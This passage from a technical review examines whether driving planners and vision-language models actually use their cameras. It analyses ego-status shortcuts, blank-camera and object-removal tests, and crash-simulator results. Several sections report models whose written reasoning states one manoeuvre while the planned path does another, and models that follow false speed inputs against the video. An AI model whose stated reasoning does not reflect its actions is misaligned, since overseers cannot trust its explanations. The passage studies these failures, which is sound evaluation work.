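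With no pictures at all, Gemma-4-12B, one of the four, failed to abstain on only about 19 of the 2,991 questions in the full test, which covers other topics as well as manoeuvres. It must therefore have abstained on at least 142 of the 161 manoeuvre questions, even if all 19 failures were among them. With some pictures present, it abstained on none of the 161. As with MiniCPM, the presence of a picture seems to have mattered more than whether it showed what the decision required. This is partly excusable, because a moving car has to do something and choosing "slow" on incomplete evidence can be sensible.

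Real photographs influence the choice of speed. In *Speed in the Blind Spot*, Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026) showed ten general models front-camera frames from nuScenes and asked whether the car should stop, drive slowly or drive at a moderate speed over the next few seconds. They scored the answers with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three answers. The prompt was the same for every frame, so a model that ignored the picture would be expected to score at most 33.3%, whatever mix of answers it gave. Seven of the ten scored higher, with Qwen3-VL-8B the best at 51.8%. This shows, even without a blank-image run, that these seven used something in the picture.

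The models used the video less when the prompt included a speed. Adding the car's true current speed raised the best score to 73.0%, with five frames. When Winter and colleagues gave a false speed, performance dropped sharply, because the models often followed the number even where the video contradicted it. When the models had to predict the speed itself, even the best did worse, by an average of 6.5 kilometres per hour, than assuming that the car would keep its current speed.

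## Can a trajectory planner trained without cameras match one trained with them?

A planner trained without cameras can match one trained with them on the usual nuScenes and nuPlan scores. In 2023, small networks that received only the car's own motion and a driving command scored as well on nuScenes as planners with six cameras. In 2025, a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model trained without images scored as well on nuPlan as the same model trained with them. Both results depend heavily on how far ahead the planners had to predict and on what happened in the recorded drives.

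### How far speed and recent positions go

A planner can continue steady motion or steady braking without a camera, as the earlier example of a car at 10 metres per second showed. It doesn't need a speed reading if it has recent positions, because the gaps between them show how fast the car is going and whether it is slowing down. It can also continue a bend, because recent headings give the turning rate. At 10 metres per second, a car turning at 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) per second ends up about 4.5 metres to the side after three seconds.

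Past motion cannot reveal a change that hasn't started, such as braking for a light that turns red a second from now. How much such a change costs depends partly on the scoring. Many nuScenes comparisons measure the displacement error from the human path every half-second, average it over the first one, two and three seconds, and then average those three results. If $d(t)$ is the error $t$ seconds ahead, the final figure is

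$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{T=1}^{3}\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{i=1}^{2T} d(i/2).$$

The position half a second ahead is included in all three averages and gets 30.6% of the weight, while the position three seconds ahead gets only 5.6%. The table shows the results for a planner that always predicts a steady 10 metres per second.

| What the driver does | Error after 3 seconds (m) | Final figure (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going | 0 | 0 |
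| Brakes gently (1 m/s²) at once | 4.5 | 1.05 |
| Brakes gently after 1.5 seconds | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| Brakes hard (6 m/s²) after 1.5 seconds | 6.75 | 0.65 |

In the last case, the car makes an emergency stop, but the predicted path continues straight and ends more than a car's length too far ahead. The final figure is still better than the 0.83 metres Li and colleagues measured on ordinary nuScenes driving for a very similar rule, continuing straight at the current speed.

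### Two small networks on nuScenes

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a network called AD-MLP that receives no camera or laser data. Its input is 21 numbers. Twelve give the car's position and heading at four past moments, six give its velocity and acceleration (including turning), and three encode a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. The network has three layers and about 283,000 weights.

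AD-MLP's mean displacement error from the human path was 0.29 metres. VAD, the best camera-based planner in the comparison, had an error of 0.37 metres even though it also received ego status. With past positions alone, AD-MLP's error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration cut it to 0.49, then adding velocity cut it to 0.35, and adding the command cut it to 0.29.

The command was derived from the path that the planner had to predict, so it gave away part of the answer. Zhai and colleagues followed common practice and set it to "turn left" or "turn right" whenever the human driver ended up more than 2 metres to that side within the next three seconds. A real navigation system gives directions based on the route, so it wouldn't signal that the driver is about to swerve 2 metres around a parked van.

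The comparison also lists UniAD, another camera-based planner, at 1.03 metres. That is more than three times AD-MLP's figure, but the two were calculated differently. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) notes that the official code for VAD and for an older planner, ST-P3, scores paths differently from UniAD's. AD-MLP used ST-P3's scoring method, so only its comparison with VAD is close to fair.

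Li and colleagues scored every planner with the same code. They also removed past positions from AD-MLP's input, because a human driver had produced them and no other method in the comparison used them. The resulting network, Ego-MLP, received only velocity, acceleration, turning and the command. The table compares it with camera-based planners that Li and colleagues ran with and without ego status. BEV-Planner is a simple camera-based planner of their own.

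| Planner | Cameras | Ego status | Displacement error from human path (m) | Collisions | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | no | yes | 0.83 | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | no | yes | 0.35 | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | yes | no | 1.25 | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | yes | yes | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
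| BEV-Planner | yes | no | 0.55 | 0.59% | 4.26% |
| BEV-Planner | yes | yes | 0.35 | 0.34% | 3.16% |

No camera-based planner had a lower displacement error than Ego-MLP, and those without ego status did much worse. The cameras may still have supplied information. Speed is hard to estimate from images, and a planner whose estimate is off by 1 metre per second will be 3 metres out after three seconds, even if it perceives the road perfectly.

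Cameras did help with staying on the road. UniAD without ego status had almost three times Ego-MLP's displacement error, but its paths crossed the edge of the road about a third less often. Li and colleagues introduced the measure of edge crossings because the two usual measures hardly penalised leaving the road.

The usual collision rate can also count near misses as collisions, because the calculation divides the road into half-metre squares. Zhai and colleagues found that it counted about 2% of the human drivers' paths as collisions, although none of the drivers had hit anything. AD-MLP's collision rate was 0.19%, against 0.14% for VAD, a difference of two or three cases out of 4,819.

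### Why ego status was enough

Li and colleagues give two main reasons. First, 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually good enough. Zhai and colleagues found a similar pattern in the training data, where nearly 70% of headings stayed within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of straight ahead. Second, the usual scores average over all cases, so the many easy ones hide how a planner does in the rest.

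Average scores can be misleading. Li and colleagues trained a version of BEV-Planner that also had to recognise the road layout. Its displacement error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres and its overall collision rate from 0.59% to 0.89%, but its collision rate when commanded to turn fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Turns make up only 13% of the evaluation, so this improvement counted for little in the overall collision rate.

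A planner that has cameras may also learn little from them. BEV-Planner learned much faster when it received ego status, but its image features then responded mostly to the area immediately around and behind the car. Without ego status, they responded to the road ahead. Li and colleagues infer that the version with ego status had learned almost nothing useful from the images. Presumably, speed and acceleration already predict most paths closely, so the images could reduce the error much further in only a few training examples.

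Zhai and colleagues call AD-MLP an "impractical toy" that could not drive in the real world. They were criticizing the evaluation, which researchers still use. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, compares planners by their nuScenes displacement error.

### A driving VLM trained without images

Song and colleagues ran a similar comparison on large models that explain a plan before giving it. They built a dataset, DriveMind, from about 50,000 nuPlan examples covering 61 kinds of driving situation. To keep ordinary driving from dominating the dataset, they sampled each kind in proportion to the square root of how often it occurs, so a situation 100 times as common as another appears only 10 times as often.

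Each example has pictures from eight cameras and a text prompt. The prompt gives the car's current speed, its positions and speeds over the past three seconds, the lane's speed limit and a point further along the route. The model writes out its reasoning, then predicts the car's position and speed every 0.2 seconds for three seconds. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for the training examples, and human reviewers checked about 10% of it. For the final driving decision, GPT-4.1 was given the human driver's future path and told not to reveal it.

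Song and colleagues then trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different parts of this information missing. The versions without vision received no pictures in training or testing. The test covered 200 scenarios of each of 14 types. The table gives the three-second results, with scores out of 100.

| Model | Images | Reasoning | Text information | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | At-fault collisions |
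|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | yes | yes | all | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | yes | no | all | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | no | no | all | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | yes | yes | no history | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | yes | yes | no history or current motion | 57.70 | 81.32 | 5.27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | yes | yes | no history, current motion or navigation | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |
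| LLaVA-1.6 | yes | yes | all | 92.22 | 91.32 | 3.05% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | no | no | all | 93.03 | 92.87 | 2.09% |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the model had images, and their scores are practically the same. With 2,800 scenarios, a collision rate of 2.5% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 points, so the difference of 0.1 is well within the noise. The blind version's path differed from the human path by 0.32 metres on average, against 0.33 with images. LLaVA-1.6 did slightly better without images, but that version also lacked the reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing the images. A third system, OmniDrive, trains on questions about what would happen if the car took a different path, partly to reduce its reliance on ego status. Its open-loop score still fell from 92.96 to 57.32 without the text information.

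Song and colleagues treat the low scores without text as further evidence that the models had learned a shortcut. But any planner would lose some points without text, because the pictures came from a single moment and could not show the car's speed. The closed-loop score, which doesn't require the model to match the human driver's speed exactly, fell by 13 points, while the open-loop score fell by 38. The version without text may therefore have been using its pictures quite well. A version trained with neither pictures nor text would have helped to show whether it was, but the study did not include one.

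### What the text reveals about the road

The route point and speed limit in the text describe the road, although Song and colleagues write that the text contains no information about environmental conditions. One of their examples shows how useful these two details can be. The car is moving at 3.72 metres per second in a gentle left-hand bend, and three seconds later the human driver has reached a point 9.82 metres ahead and 1.89 metres to the left.

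Continuing at the current velocity misses that point by about 2.6 metres. Continuing the turn from the past three seconds at a constant speed reduces the error to about 1.2 metres. The remaining error is mostly due to the driver slowing down, which the earlier speeds don't predict. But the prompt gives a speed limit of 3.24 metres per second, and the driver's speed after three seconds is 3.21. Assuming the car slows steadily to the limit halves the error again, to about 0.6 metres.

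A model trained on 50,000 examples could easily learn such a rule. The model "without vision" in this study still received a few facts about its surroundings that a real car would get from a map.

### Training by reward

Song and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to see whether it would make the models use their reasoning. The model produced eight answers to each of 1,000 new examples, and training made the better-scoring answers more likely. The fully trained Qwen model's closed-loop score fell slightly, from 92.38 to 91.74.

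Reinforcement learning with the text information raised the scores of Qwen without the earlier training from 31.50 to 77.84 in open-loop evaluation and from 36.99 to 84.51 in closed-loop. When Song and colleagues withheld that information, the scores were only 27.84 and 55.44. Compared with the untrained model, the open-loop score was lower and collisions rose from 9.87% to 20.41%, but the closed-loop score was higher, so their description of the result as well below the untrained model is only partly correct.

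They consider these runs their strongest evidence that the plan does not depend on the reasoning, but the rewards used in training make that evidence less convincing. Two rewards measured how close the predicted positions and speeds were to the human driver's, and the third checked the format of the answer. No reward depended on whether the reasoning was correct or whether the plan followed from it. A model could collect nearly all the reward by extrapolating the car's motion, so training did little to discourage this.

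### Attention figures

When a language model produces a word or number, its attention weights determine how much information it uses from each earlier part of its input and output. Song and colleagues added up these weights for the model with both kinds of training. The images got 11.5% of the attention in the final layer while the model wrote its reasoning, but only 1.8% while it wrote the path. During path writing, the text about the car got 27.0% and the model's own reasoning got 19.4%. In OmniDrive, the images got 4.1% during planning and the text about the car got 24.0%.

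Song and colleagues conclude that the model relies almost exclusively on the text when it plans. They may be right, but the attention figures are weak evidence for this. The three shares for the Qwen model add up to 48% of its attention. The other 52% went to text that they do not break down, which probably includes the instructions and the numbers the model had already written. If attention measured influence, this text would affect the plan more than the car's speed and history.

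An attention weight is also only half of the calculation. The model multiplies each weight $a_j$ by a vector $v_j$ that holds the information from position $j$, then adds up the results:

$$\text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

A smaller weight can have a larger effect if it applies to a longer vector. A weight of 2% on a vector of length 20 contributes 0.4, while a weight of 27% on a vector of length 1 contributes 0.27.

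Visual information can also reach the plan indirectly. If the model attends to a red light while reasoning and writes "red light", the plan can use those words without further attention to the image. An average over many frames can also hide the rare ones where the camera matters. A model that needs the image in only one frame out of 50 could still have a very low average share of attention to it.

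Changing one input while keeping the others fixed is a better test of cause. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, did this with Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, which also writes out its reasoning before it plans. They took a scene with a stopped car 8 metres ahead and turned that car so it stood across the lane. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned driving distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the car also changed the picture, so the test does not completely isolate the effect of the reasoning. It is still much stronger evidence than attention shares that a plan can fail to reflect the reasoning written just before it.

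### Disturbing the ego status

Song and colleagues also ran two tests that changed the input without retraining the models. In one, they added a sideways velocity equal to 10% of the car's speed. This moved the end of the planned path sideways by an average of 8.71 metres for the Qwen model and 7.58 metres for OmniDrive.

A car that simply moved at the false velocity would drift much less. At 10 metres per second, its sideways velocity would be 1 metre per second, which adds up to 3 metres over three seconds. To drift 8.71 metres in that time, the car would have to be travelling at 29 metres per second, or about 104 kilometres per hour. The models evidently treated the sideways motion as the start of a turn and continued the turn.

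A sensible planner could have noticed the error, since the past positions and the view of the lane were inconsistent with a sudden slide. But images from a single moment can't directly contradict a reported velocity. The test therefore shows that the models rely heavily on the velocity, but it doesn't show that they ignore the images.

An example at a red light is harder to excuse. The Qwen model's reasoning correctly says to remain stopped, yet its path moves about 3 metres sideways without going forward at all, which no ordinary car can do. (The false velocity in this example can't have been 10% of the car's speed, because the car was stationary.)

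In the other test, Song and colleagues left the current motion unchanged and mirrored the sideways part of the history, so that a car that had been drifting left now appeared to have been drifting right. Both models reversed the direction of their planned manoeuvre every time. In one case, the Qwen model wrote that the road curved left and that the car should steer left, then planned a path to the right. Here the picture did contain the information needed to correct the mistake, and the model had described it. The result shows that the models followed the history when it conflicted with the picture, but not how much the picture contributes when the two agree.

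A planner trained with images can also be tested without them. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in *Drive-R1* that one such planner did slightly better on nuScenes scenes when they left the images out.

### Does the match mean that driving doesn't need vision?

The equal scores show that this benchmark does not require images. We could conclude the same about driving only if the benchmark tested situations in which a driver has to look, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does.

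One reason is that Song and colleagues report closed-loop results at only one, two and three seconds, whereas nuPlan's simulations normally last 15 seconds. The blind model's at-fault collision rate rises from zero to 0.36% and then 2.45% over those horizons, which suggests that it would be higher in longer runs. The version with images has the same rates at one and two seconds and a rate of 2.55% at three, so it had not learned to use the images to avoid these collisions.

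Small networks do badly when they drive for the full 15 seconds. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested one that received only the car's current motion. It scored 69 out of 100 when predicting a human path eight seconds ahead, but only 50 when it drove. Adding two seconds of history raised the prediction score to 72 but cut the driving score to 34. Once the car drifts slightly, its history includes the drift, and a network that extrapolates from that history continues the drift until the car leaves the road.

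Dauner and colleagues' network scored only 50 even when it received both its history and the centre line of the route, so knowing the route is unlikely to explain Song and colleagues' 92.54 by itself. The models and training data differ in many ways, but a much shorter drive seems the most likely reason for the gap.

The other traffic in the test also favoured extrapolation. Song and colleagues used nuPlan's non-reactive mode, in which other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. Those movements were recorded around a human driver who was watching the road, so a planner that reproduces the human path from past motion will avoid most of the traffic without detecting it. In Dauner and colleagues' tests, replaying the human path scored 94 in this mode and 80 when the other vehicles reacted.

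Tests with reactive traffic might still fail to reveal that a planner is blind. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) explains that nuPlan's reactive vehicles brake for a car in front of them. They can therefore prevent some of the collisions a blind car would otherwise cause. The network with only current motion scored 51 with reactive traffic and 50 without it. But *CaRL* (2025) reports that planners trained to imitate human drivers tend to lose points when traffic reacts, and one fell from 90 to 83.

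The version with images may also have been at a disadvantage. nuPlan does not render new camera images (*NuPlan*, 2021), and Song and colleagues mention no substitute. If the car drifted by a metre, the text would give its new position, but the images would still show the road from the old one. A planner that relied on the images could do worse for that reason alone.

nuPlan's open-loop score is also too coarse to register many mistakes. At the three-second horizon, a path counts as a miss only if it strays more than 6 metres from the human one, and a scenario can contain up to 30% misses before its score drops to zero. A prediction that ran through an emergency stop could end 5.6 metres too far on and still not count as a miss.

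The largest problem is probably that recordings rarely show a car heading at speed towards something stationary in its lane, because human drivers look ahead and slow down early. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of such frames in nuScenes. They then collected 273 moments from another set of real drives in which a stationary object lay 8 to 45 metres ahead. Most of these objects were cars parked at the kerb, and none required braking. Alpamayo-1.5, with its cameras working, planned a path through the object in 2.5% of samples. It did so in 58.1% of samples when they put obstacles directly in the lane in a simulator.

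Blind planners also do worse when scenes are more varied. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested AD-MLP on a wider range of driving behaviour than nuScenes contains. AD-MLP completed 1% of the closed-loop drives successfully, compared with 10% for TCP, which uses a camera. It also had the highest open-loop displacement error of the planners tested, although on nuScenes it had beaten the camera-based planners on that measure.

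## What changes when a trained planner's cameras are blanked?

A planner trained with cameras has had no chance to adapt to their absence, unlike one trained without them. Even so, blanking its cameras may barely raise its error on recorded drives. The effect is somewhat larger in a crash simulator, and some models' planned paths move by several metres. These results look inconsistent partly because researchers measured different things.

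### Error on recorded drives

Removing the picture raised Impromptu-VLA's error on nuScenes by only 7.1%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. When He and colleagues replaced each picture with random noise instead, the error was 0.323 metres. They also degraded the picture in 13 other ways, such as lowering its resolution or shuffling its parts, and the errors all fell between 0.311 and 0.333 metres.

The published averages don't show whether the 2.2-centimetre rise in error came from a tiny change on every frame or a large change on a few. If it all came from one frame in 100, the error on those frames would have risen by 2.2 metres.

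Besides the VAD planner described earlier, which receives ego status, Li and colleagues blanked the cameras of a version without it.

| VAD version | Cameras | Displacement error from human path (m) | Collisions | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ego status | working | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| With ego status | blank | 0.46 | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Without ego status | working | 1.25 | 1.09% | 3.82% |
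| Without ego status | blank | 4.33 | 7.63% | 3.81% |

VAD also detects other road users and maps the road, and with blank cameras its scores on both tasks fell to zero. Yet the paths planned by the version with ego status were on average only 9 centimetres further from the human ones than they were with working cameras. Simulated snow, fog, glare and rain raised the error to 0.44 or 0.45 metres, almost as much as blank cameras did. By contrast, halving the reported speed while the cameras worked raised the error to 3.19 metres.

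The drop in performance looks smaller in displacement error than in the other measures. Over the full three seconds, the share of paths that hit something rose from 0.67% to 1.21%, or from about 34 to 62 of the 5,119 test cases. Road-edge crossings rose by half.

In the version without ego status, blanking the cameras more than tripled the error. Averaged over the first one, two and three seconds, the error was 2.59, 4.32 and 6.09 metres. A planner that got its own speed wrong by 3.46 metres per second and everything else right would have errors of 2.60, 4.33 and 6.06 metres. So this version probably lost mainly its estimate of the car's speed, which it had to get from the pictures, rather than a close response to the road and traffic.

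The planner's rate of road-edge crossings hardly changed, but only because two effects cancelled out. Crossings rose from 9.1% to 17.6% when the command was to turn, but fell from 3.1% to 1.7% when it was to go straight, as it was in 87% of cases. (The paper's table appears to have the turn and straight labels swapped, but its text and the overall rates support this reading.) Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the model driving conservatively straight ahead when it had no picture.

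### Crashes in a simulator

He and colleagues ran their closed-loop tests in NeuroNCAP. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, describe three kinds of scenario: a vehicle standing in the lane, an oncoming vehicle that has drifted into the lane, and a vehicle crossing from the side. In each, the car will crash after about four seconds if it keeps its speed and steering. Avoiding the crash earns 5 points. Otherwise, with impact speed $v_i$ and the impact speed $v_r$ that would result from doing nothing, the score is

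$$4 \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{v_i}{v_r}\right).$$

He and colleagues also scored a run as zero if the car left the drivable area. They ran each scenario 30 times. The table shows five of their conditions.

| Picture | Error on nuScenes (m) | Safety score | Collisions | Left the drivable area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.311 | 1.555 | 76.6% | 1.5% |
| Random noise | 0.323 | 1.471 | 73.7% | 5.4% |
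| None | 0.333 | 1.328 | 79.3% | 0.9% |
| Resolution cut by 90% | 0.319 | 1.066 | 85.0% | 1.7% |
| Large blocks shuffled | 0.325 | 1.680 | 73.1% | 1.7% |

Removing the picture cut the safety score by 14.6%. He et al. conclude that closed-loop driving depends on vision more than open-loop prediction does. That is plausible, but comparing 14.6% with 7.1% is weak support for it, because the first is a change in a score out of 5 and the second is a change in an error measured in metres.

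The model also had little room to get worse in the simulator. It crashed in 76.6% of runs with its camera working, so blanking the camera could cause new crashes only in the other 23.4%. With the camera blanked, it still avoided a crash in 20.7% of runs, where it must have slowed or steered for some reason other than the obstacle. The working camera therefore prevented a net of about 3 crashes per 100 runs.

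The scores can also be used to estimate roughly how hard the crashes were. If we ignore the few runs that left the road, avoided crashes contributed 5 × 0.234 = 1.17 points to the score with pictures. The remaining 0.385 points came from crashes at reduced speed, which implies an average speed reduction of about 13%. Without pictures, the same calculation gives about 9%. So around 60% of the fall in the score came from additional crashes and the rest from harder crashes.

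Even these differences may be partly due to chance. He and colleagues give no error bars, and with 600 independent runs, a collision rate of 76.6% would have a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. The real margin is wider because runs of the same scenario are not fully independent.

When He and colleagues shuffled large blocks of neighbouring visual tokens inside the model, the score improved by 8%. They suggest that the fragmented scene may have looked more complicated and led to more cautious driving. If so, the model was safer for a reason unrelated to where the obstacle was. The improvement could also be due to chance.

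The low-resolution picture did more harm than no picture, and this difference is large enough to take more seriously. A severely blurred scene can mislead a model that would otherwise rely on the text. On nuScenes, however, the low-resolution picture produced a smaller error than no picture, so a developer who looked only at these open-loop results would conclude that the blur was harmless.

With random noise, collisions fell by 2.9 percentage points, while runs that left the drivable area rose by 3.9 points. Some cars may have avoided a collision only because they had driven off the road.

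The camera did help in the run described earlier, where the model slowed for a stationary car with the picture but kept driving towards it without one. The model also slowed, though less strongly, when He and colleagues discarded 75% of the visual tokens, and it slowed when they shuffled all of them. It may have still slowed because evidence of a nearby car anywhere in the picture was enough. Another possible reason is that each token kept some information about its original surroundings, because the encoder had processed the whole picture before the shuffling.

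This run shows that the camera images can help the planner avoid a crash. But it is only one run, and the collision rates suggest that such cases were uncommon or that the images caused nearly as many crashes in other runs as they prevented.

A planner can also detect an obstacle and drive into it. Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD without the extra step that adjusts a finished path to avoid collisions. The planners hit the stationary vehicle in 87.8% and 96.2% of runs. The researchers then took the objects that each planner had detected and applied a simple rule: keep a constant speed, but brake if something is less than two seconds ahead and within 2 metres to either side. With this rule, the crash rates were 9.6% and 6.0%. The planners' own perception had found the obstacle, but their paths did not take it into account. Blanking the cameras of such a planner would barely change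 its crash rate, even though its perception worked well. (The rule was no cure for everything, as it crashed in every frontal and side scenario.)

### How far the path moves

Manalu and colleagues measured how far blanking the cameras moved each model's own path. They used 799 DriveLM scenes, which come from nuScenes, and 349 driving events from Nvidia's PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

| Model | Dataset | Average distance from own earlier path (m) | Distance at the end (m) |
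|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 2.37 | 5.78 |
| ORION | DriveLM | 2.41 | 4.92 |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 2.58 | 6.08 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 3.24 | 9.44 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 3.28 | 9.26 |

These distances are more than 100 times the 2.2-centimetre rise in Impromptu-VLA's error. A planner's path can move much further than its error rises, because the error measures only the distance from the human driver's path. Suppose a human driver ends up 40 metres ahead, and a planner predicts 38 metres with working cameras and 42.3 with blank ones. Its error rises from 2 metres to 2.3, but the end of its path moves by 4.3 metres. If a queue of cars begins 41 metres ahead in the planner's lane, only the path planned with blank cameras runs into it.

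Error does set limits on movement. Let $h$ be the human's position at some moment, $a$ the planned position with the picture and $b$ the planned position without it. Then

$$\big|\,\|b-h\| - \|a-h\|\,\big| \;\le\; \|b-a\| \;\le\; \|a-h\| + \|b-h\|.$$

The same limits apply to averages. Impromptu-VLA's average errors were 0.311 and 0.333 metres, so removing the picture moved its path by an average of between 0.022 and 0.644 metres, measured at the same one-, two- and three-second marks.

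AutoVLA's path moved more than three times as far on DriveLM's scenes as Impromptu-VLA's could have moved on nuScenes, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole gap. Part of the difference could come from how far ahead each model plans, because paths spread apart over time. The way the image was removed may also matter. Manalu and colleagues blanked the cameras while He and colleagues left the picture out, although He and colleagues' limit is almost the same with noise pictures (0.634 metres). The rest is presumably a real difference between the models. Nobody can check this from these two studies, because Manalu and colleagues excluded Impromptu-VLA. Their main experiment needed reasoning about the particular scene, and Impromptu-VLA writes a fixed planning template.

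In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded scenarios, adding noise to the camera images without removing the scene completely. The heaviest noise raised the model's error from the human path only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres. Yet 70.6% of the paths moved by more than 5 metres from those the model planned with clean images.

The 5-metre threshold represents a smaller shift than it suggests. The researchers treat a 5-metre deviation as enough to take a car across several lanes at motorway speed, but their formula takes the square root of the summed squared distances at the path's 64 points. A path that shifted by 0.625 metres at every point would therefore score exactly 5. Their other figures imply an average score of about 16, equivalent to a shift of 2 metres at every point. That is still nearly seven times the rise in error.

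The distances that Manalu and colleagues found can also come from fairly mild changes in driving. Alpamayo-R1 plans 6.4 seconds ahead. If blanking changed its acceleration by a steady 0.46 metres per second squared, less than half the gentle braking in the earlier nuScenes example, the end of the path would move by 9.4 metres and the average distance would be 3.1 metres, close to the measured values. This calculation shows only that mild changes are enough to produce such distances, since the measured average could also combine many small changes with a few emergency stops.

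Camera images can improve predictions more over the longer horizon. Predicting that the car continues straight at its current speed gave an error of 6.32 metres in Priyadershi and Frtunikj's data, three times that of Alpamayo R1. Li and colleagues measured 0.83 metres for nearly the same rule on nuScenes over three seconds. A model tested on PhysicalAI-AV can therefore reduce its error more by departing from its recent motion, and the departure has more time to show.

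Some of the movement may be instability. Alpamayo samples its outputs at random, and *BADAS-3.0* (2026), which compares several driving models, reports that Alpamayo 1.5's error on nuScenes varied by up to a metre between random seeds. Using the same seed for each pair of runs, as Manalu and colleagues did, doesn't fully remove this instability, because a small change to the picture can alter one word of the reasoning and therefore everything after it. In Priyadershi and Frtunikj's tests, even the mildest noise moved 18.8% of paths past the 5-metre threshold, while the average error rose by just 0.01 metres. A tester could estimate this effect by making a harmless change to the picture and measuring how far the path moves.

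### Blanking as a yardstick

Manalu and colleagues compared these blank-camera distances with the effect of editing the reasoning that each model writes before its path. The table shows how far two kinds of edit moved the path, minus the effect of a harmless paraphrase. The brackets give this as a share of the blank-camera distance.

| Model and dataset | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten |
|---|---|---|
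| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 m (19%) | 0.196 m (8%) |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 m (7%) | −0.018 m (−1%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 m (26%) | 0.261 m (10%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 m (7%) | 0.483 m (15%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 m (0%) | 0.639 m (19%) |

Rewriting the model's decision, for example from "move right" to "move left", changed the paths of AutoVLA and ORION less than deleting the reasoning did, so the presence of text seems to have mattered more than its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Its path responded to the meaning of the text, but even the most effective edit moved it only a fifth as far as blank cameras did.

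These percentages depend as much on the blank-camera response as on the edit. An edit that moves the path by 0.3 metres would count as 9% for Alpamayo-1.5 but at least 47% for Impromptu-VLA, because removing the picture can't have moved Impromptu-VLA's path by more than 0.644 metres. Impromptu-VLA would appear to depend far more on its reasoning only because it depended less on its camera.

The percentages are probably also too low. Manalu and colleagues subtracted the effect of a paraphrase from the effect of each text edit, but subtracted nothing comparable, such as the effect of a harmless change to the picture, from the effect of blanking. The blank-camera distance therefore includes any general instability and any reaction to the strangeness of a blank picture. Their distances in metres avoid this problem and are worth reading alongside the percentages.

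### Taking one object out of the picture

If a planner's path changes when its cameras are blanked, the planner depends on the camera input in some way, but not necessarily on the traffic. De Curtò and colleagues had the same problem with general models, which changed their actions when the frames were mirrored but rarely swapped left and right. Removing a single object while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged is a more specific test.

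Manalu and colleagues chose objects cited in the models' explanations of their actions. They removed each object with an image-editing model that filled in the background. To choose the editor, they had five people rate the results of three. The winner scored 4.61 out of 5, largely because it also removed shadows, reflections and glare. If left in the image, the red glow of a missing car's brake lights could still suggest that a car was there. After further checks by hand, they had edited pictures for 157 objects from Alpamayo-1.5's explanations, 164 from Alpamayo-R1's and 104 from AutoVLA's.

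When the models ran again on the edited pictures, their reasoning never described the removed object as still present. This is good evidence that the objects in the text came from the pictures, because a model that made up lead vehicles since they are common would sometimes have still mentioned one after it was removed.

The paths were less consistent. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would move right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of its lane. After the edit, it wrote that it would move left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the two paths were nearly the same. Manalu and colleagues found such cases by inspecting the outputs and give no count or average distance, so it is unclear how common they were.

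An unchanged path can be correct. A car waiting behind a lorry at a red light should keep waiting when the lorry disappears. But if the reasoning switches from right to left and the path stays the same, at least one of the two descriptions of the plan must be wrong.

### Stated and driven direction

The same mismatch appears in unedited scenes. Manalu and colleagues took every case in which a model's reasoning called for a move left or right and checked which side its path ended on.

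| Model | Dataset | Directions that agree | Median gap between "left" and "right" paths (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | – |
| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 |

For both Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted the driven one no better than chance. The test is somewhat harsh on them because their reasoning often describes a small move within the lane, and on a left-hand bend, a car that moves half a metre to the right still ends up to the left of its original heading. AutoVLA's gap of 7 metres suggests that many of its cases were full turns, which are much easier to classify. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could produce both the correct stated direction and the correct path without either depending on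 the other.

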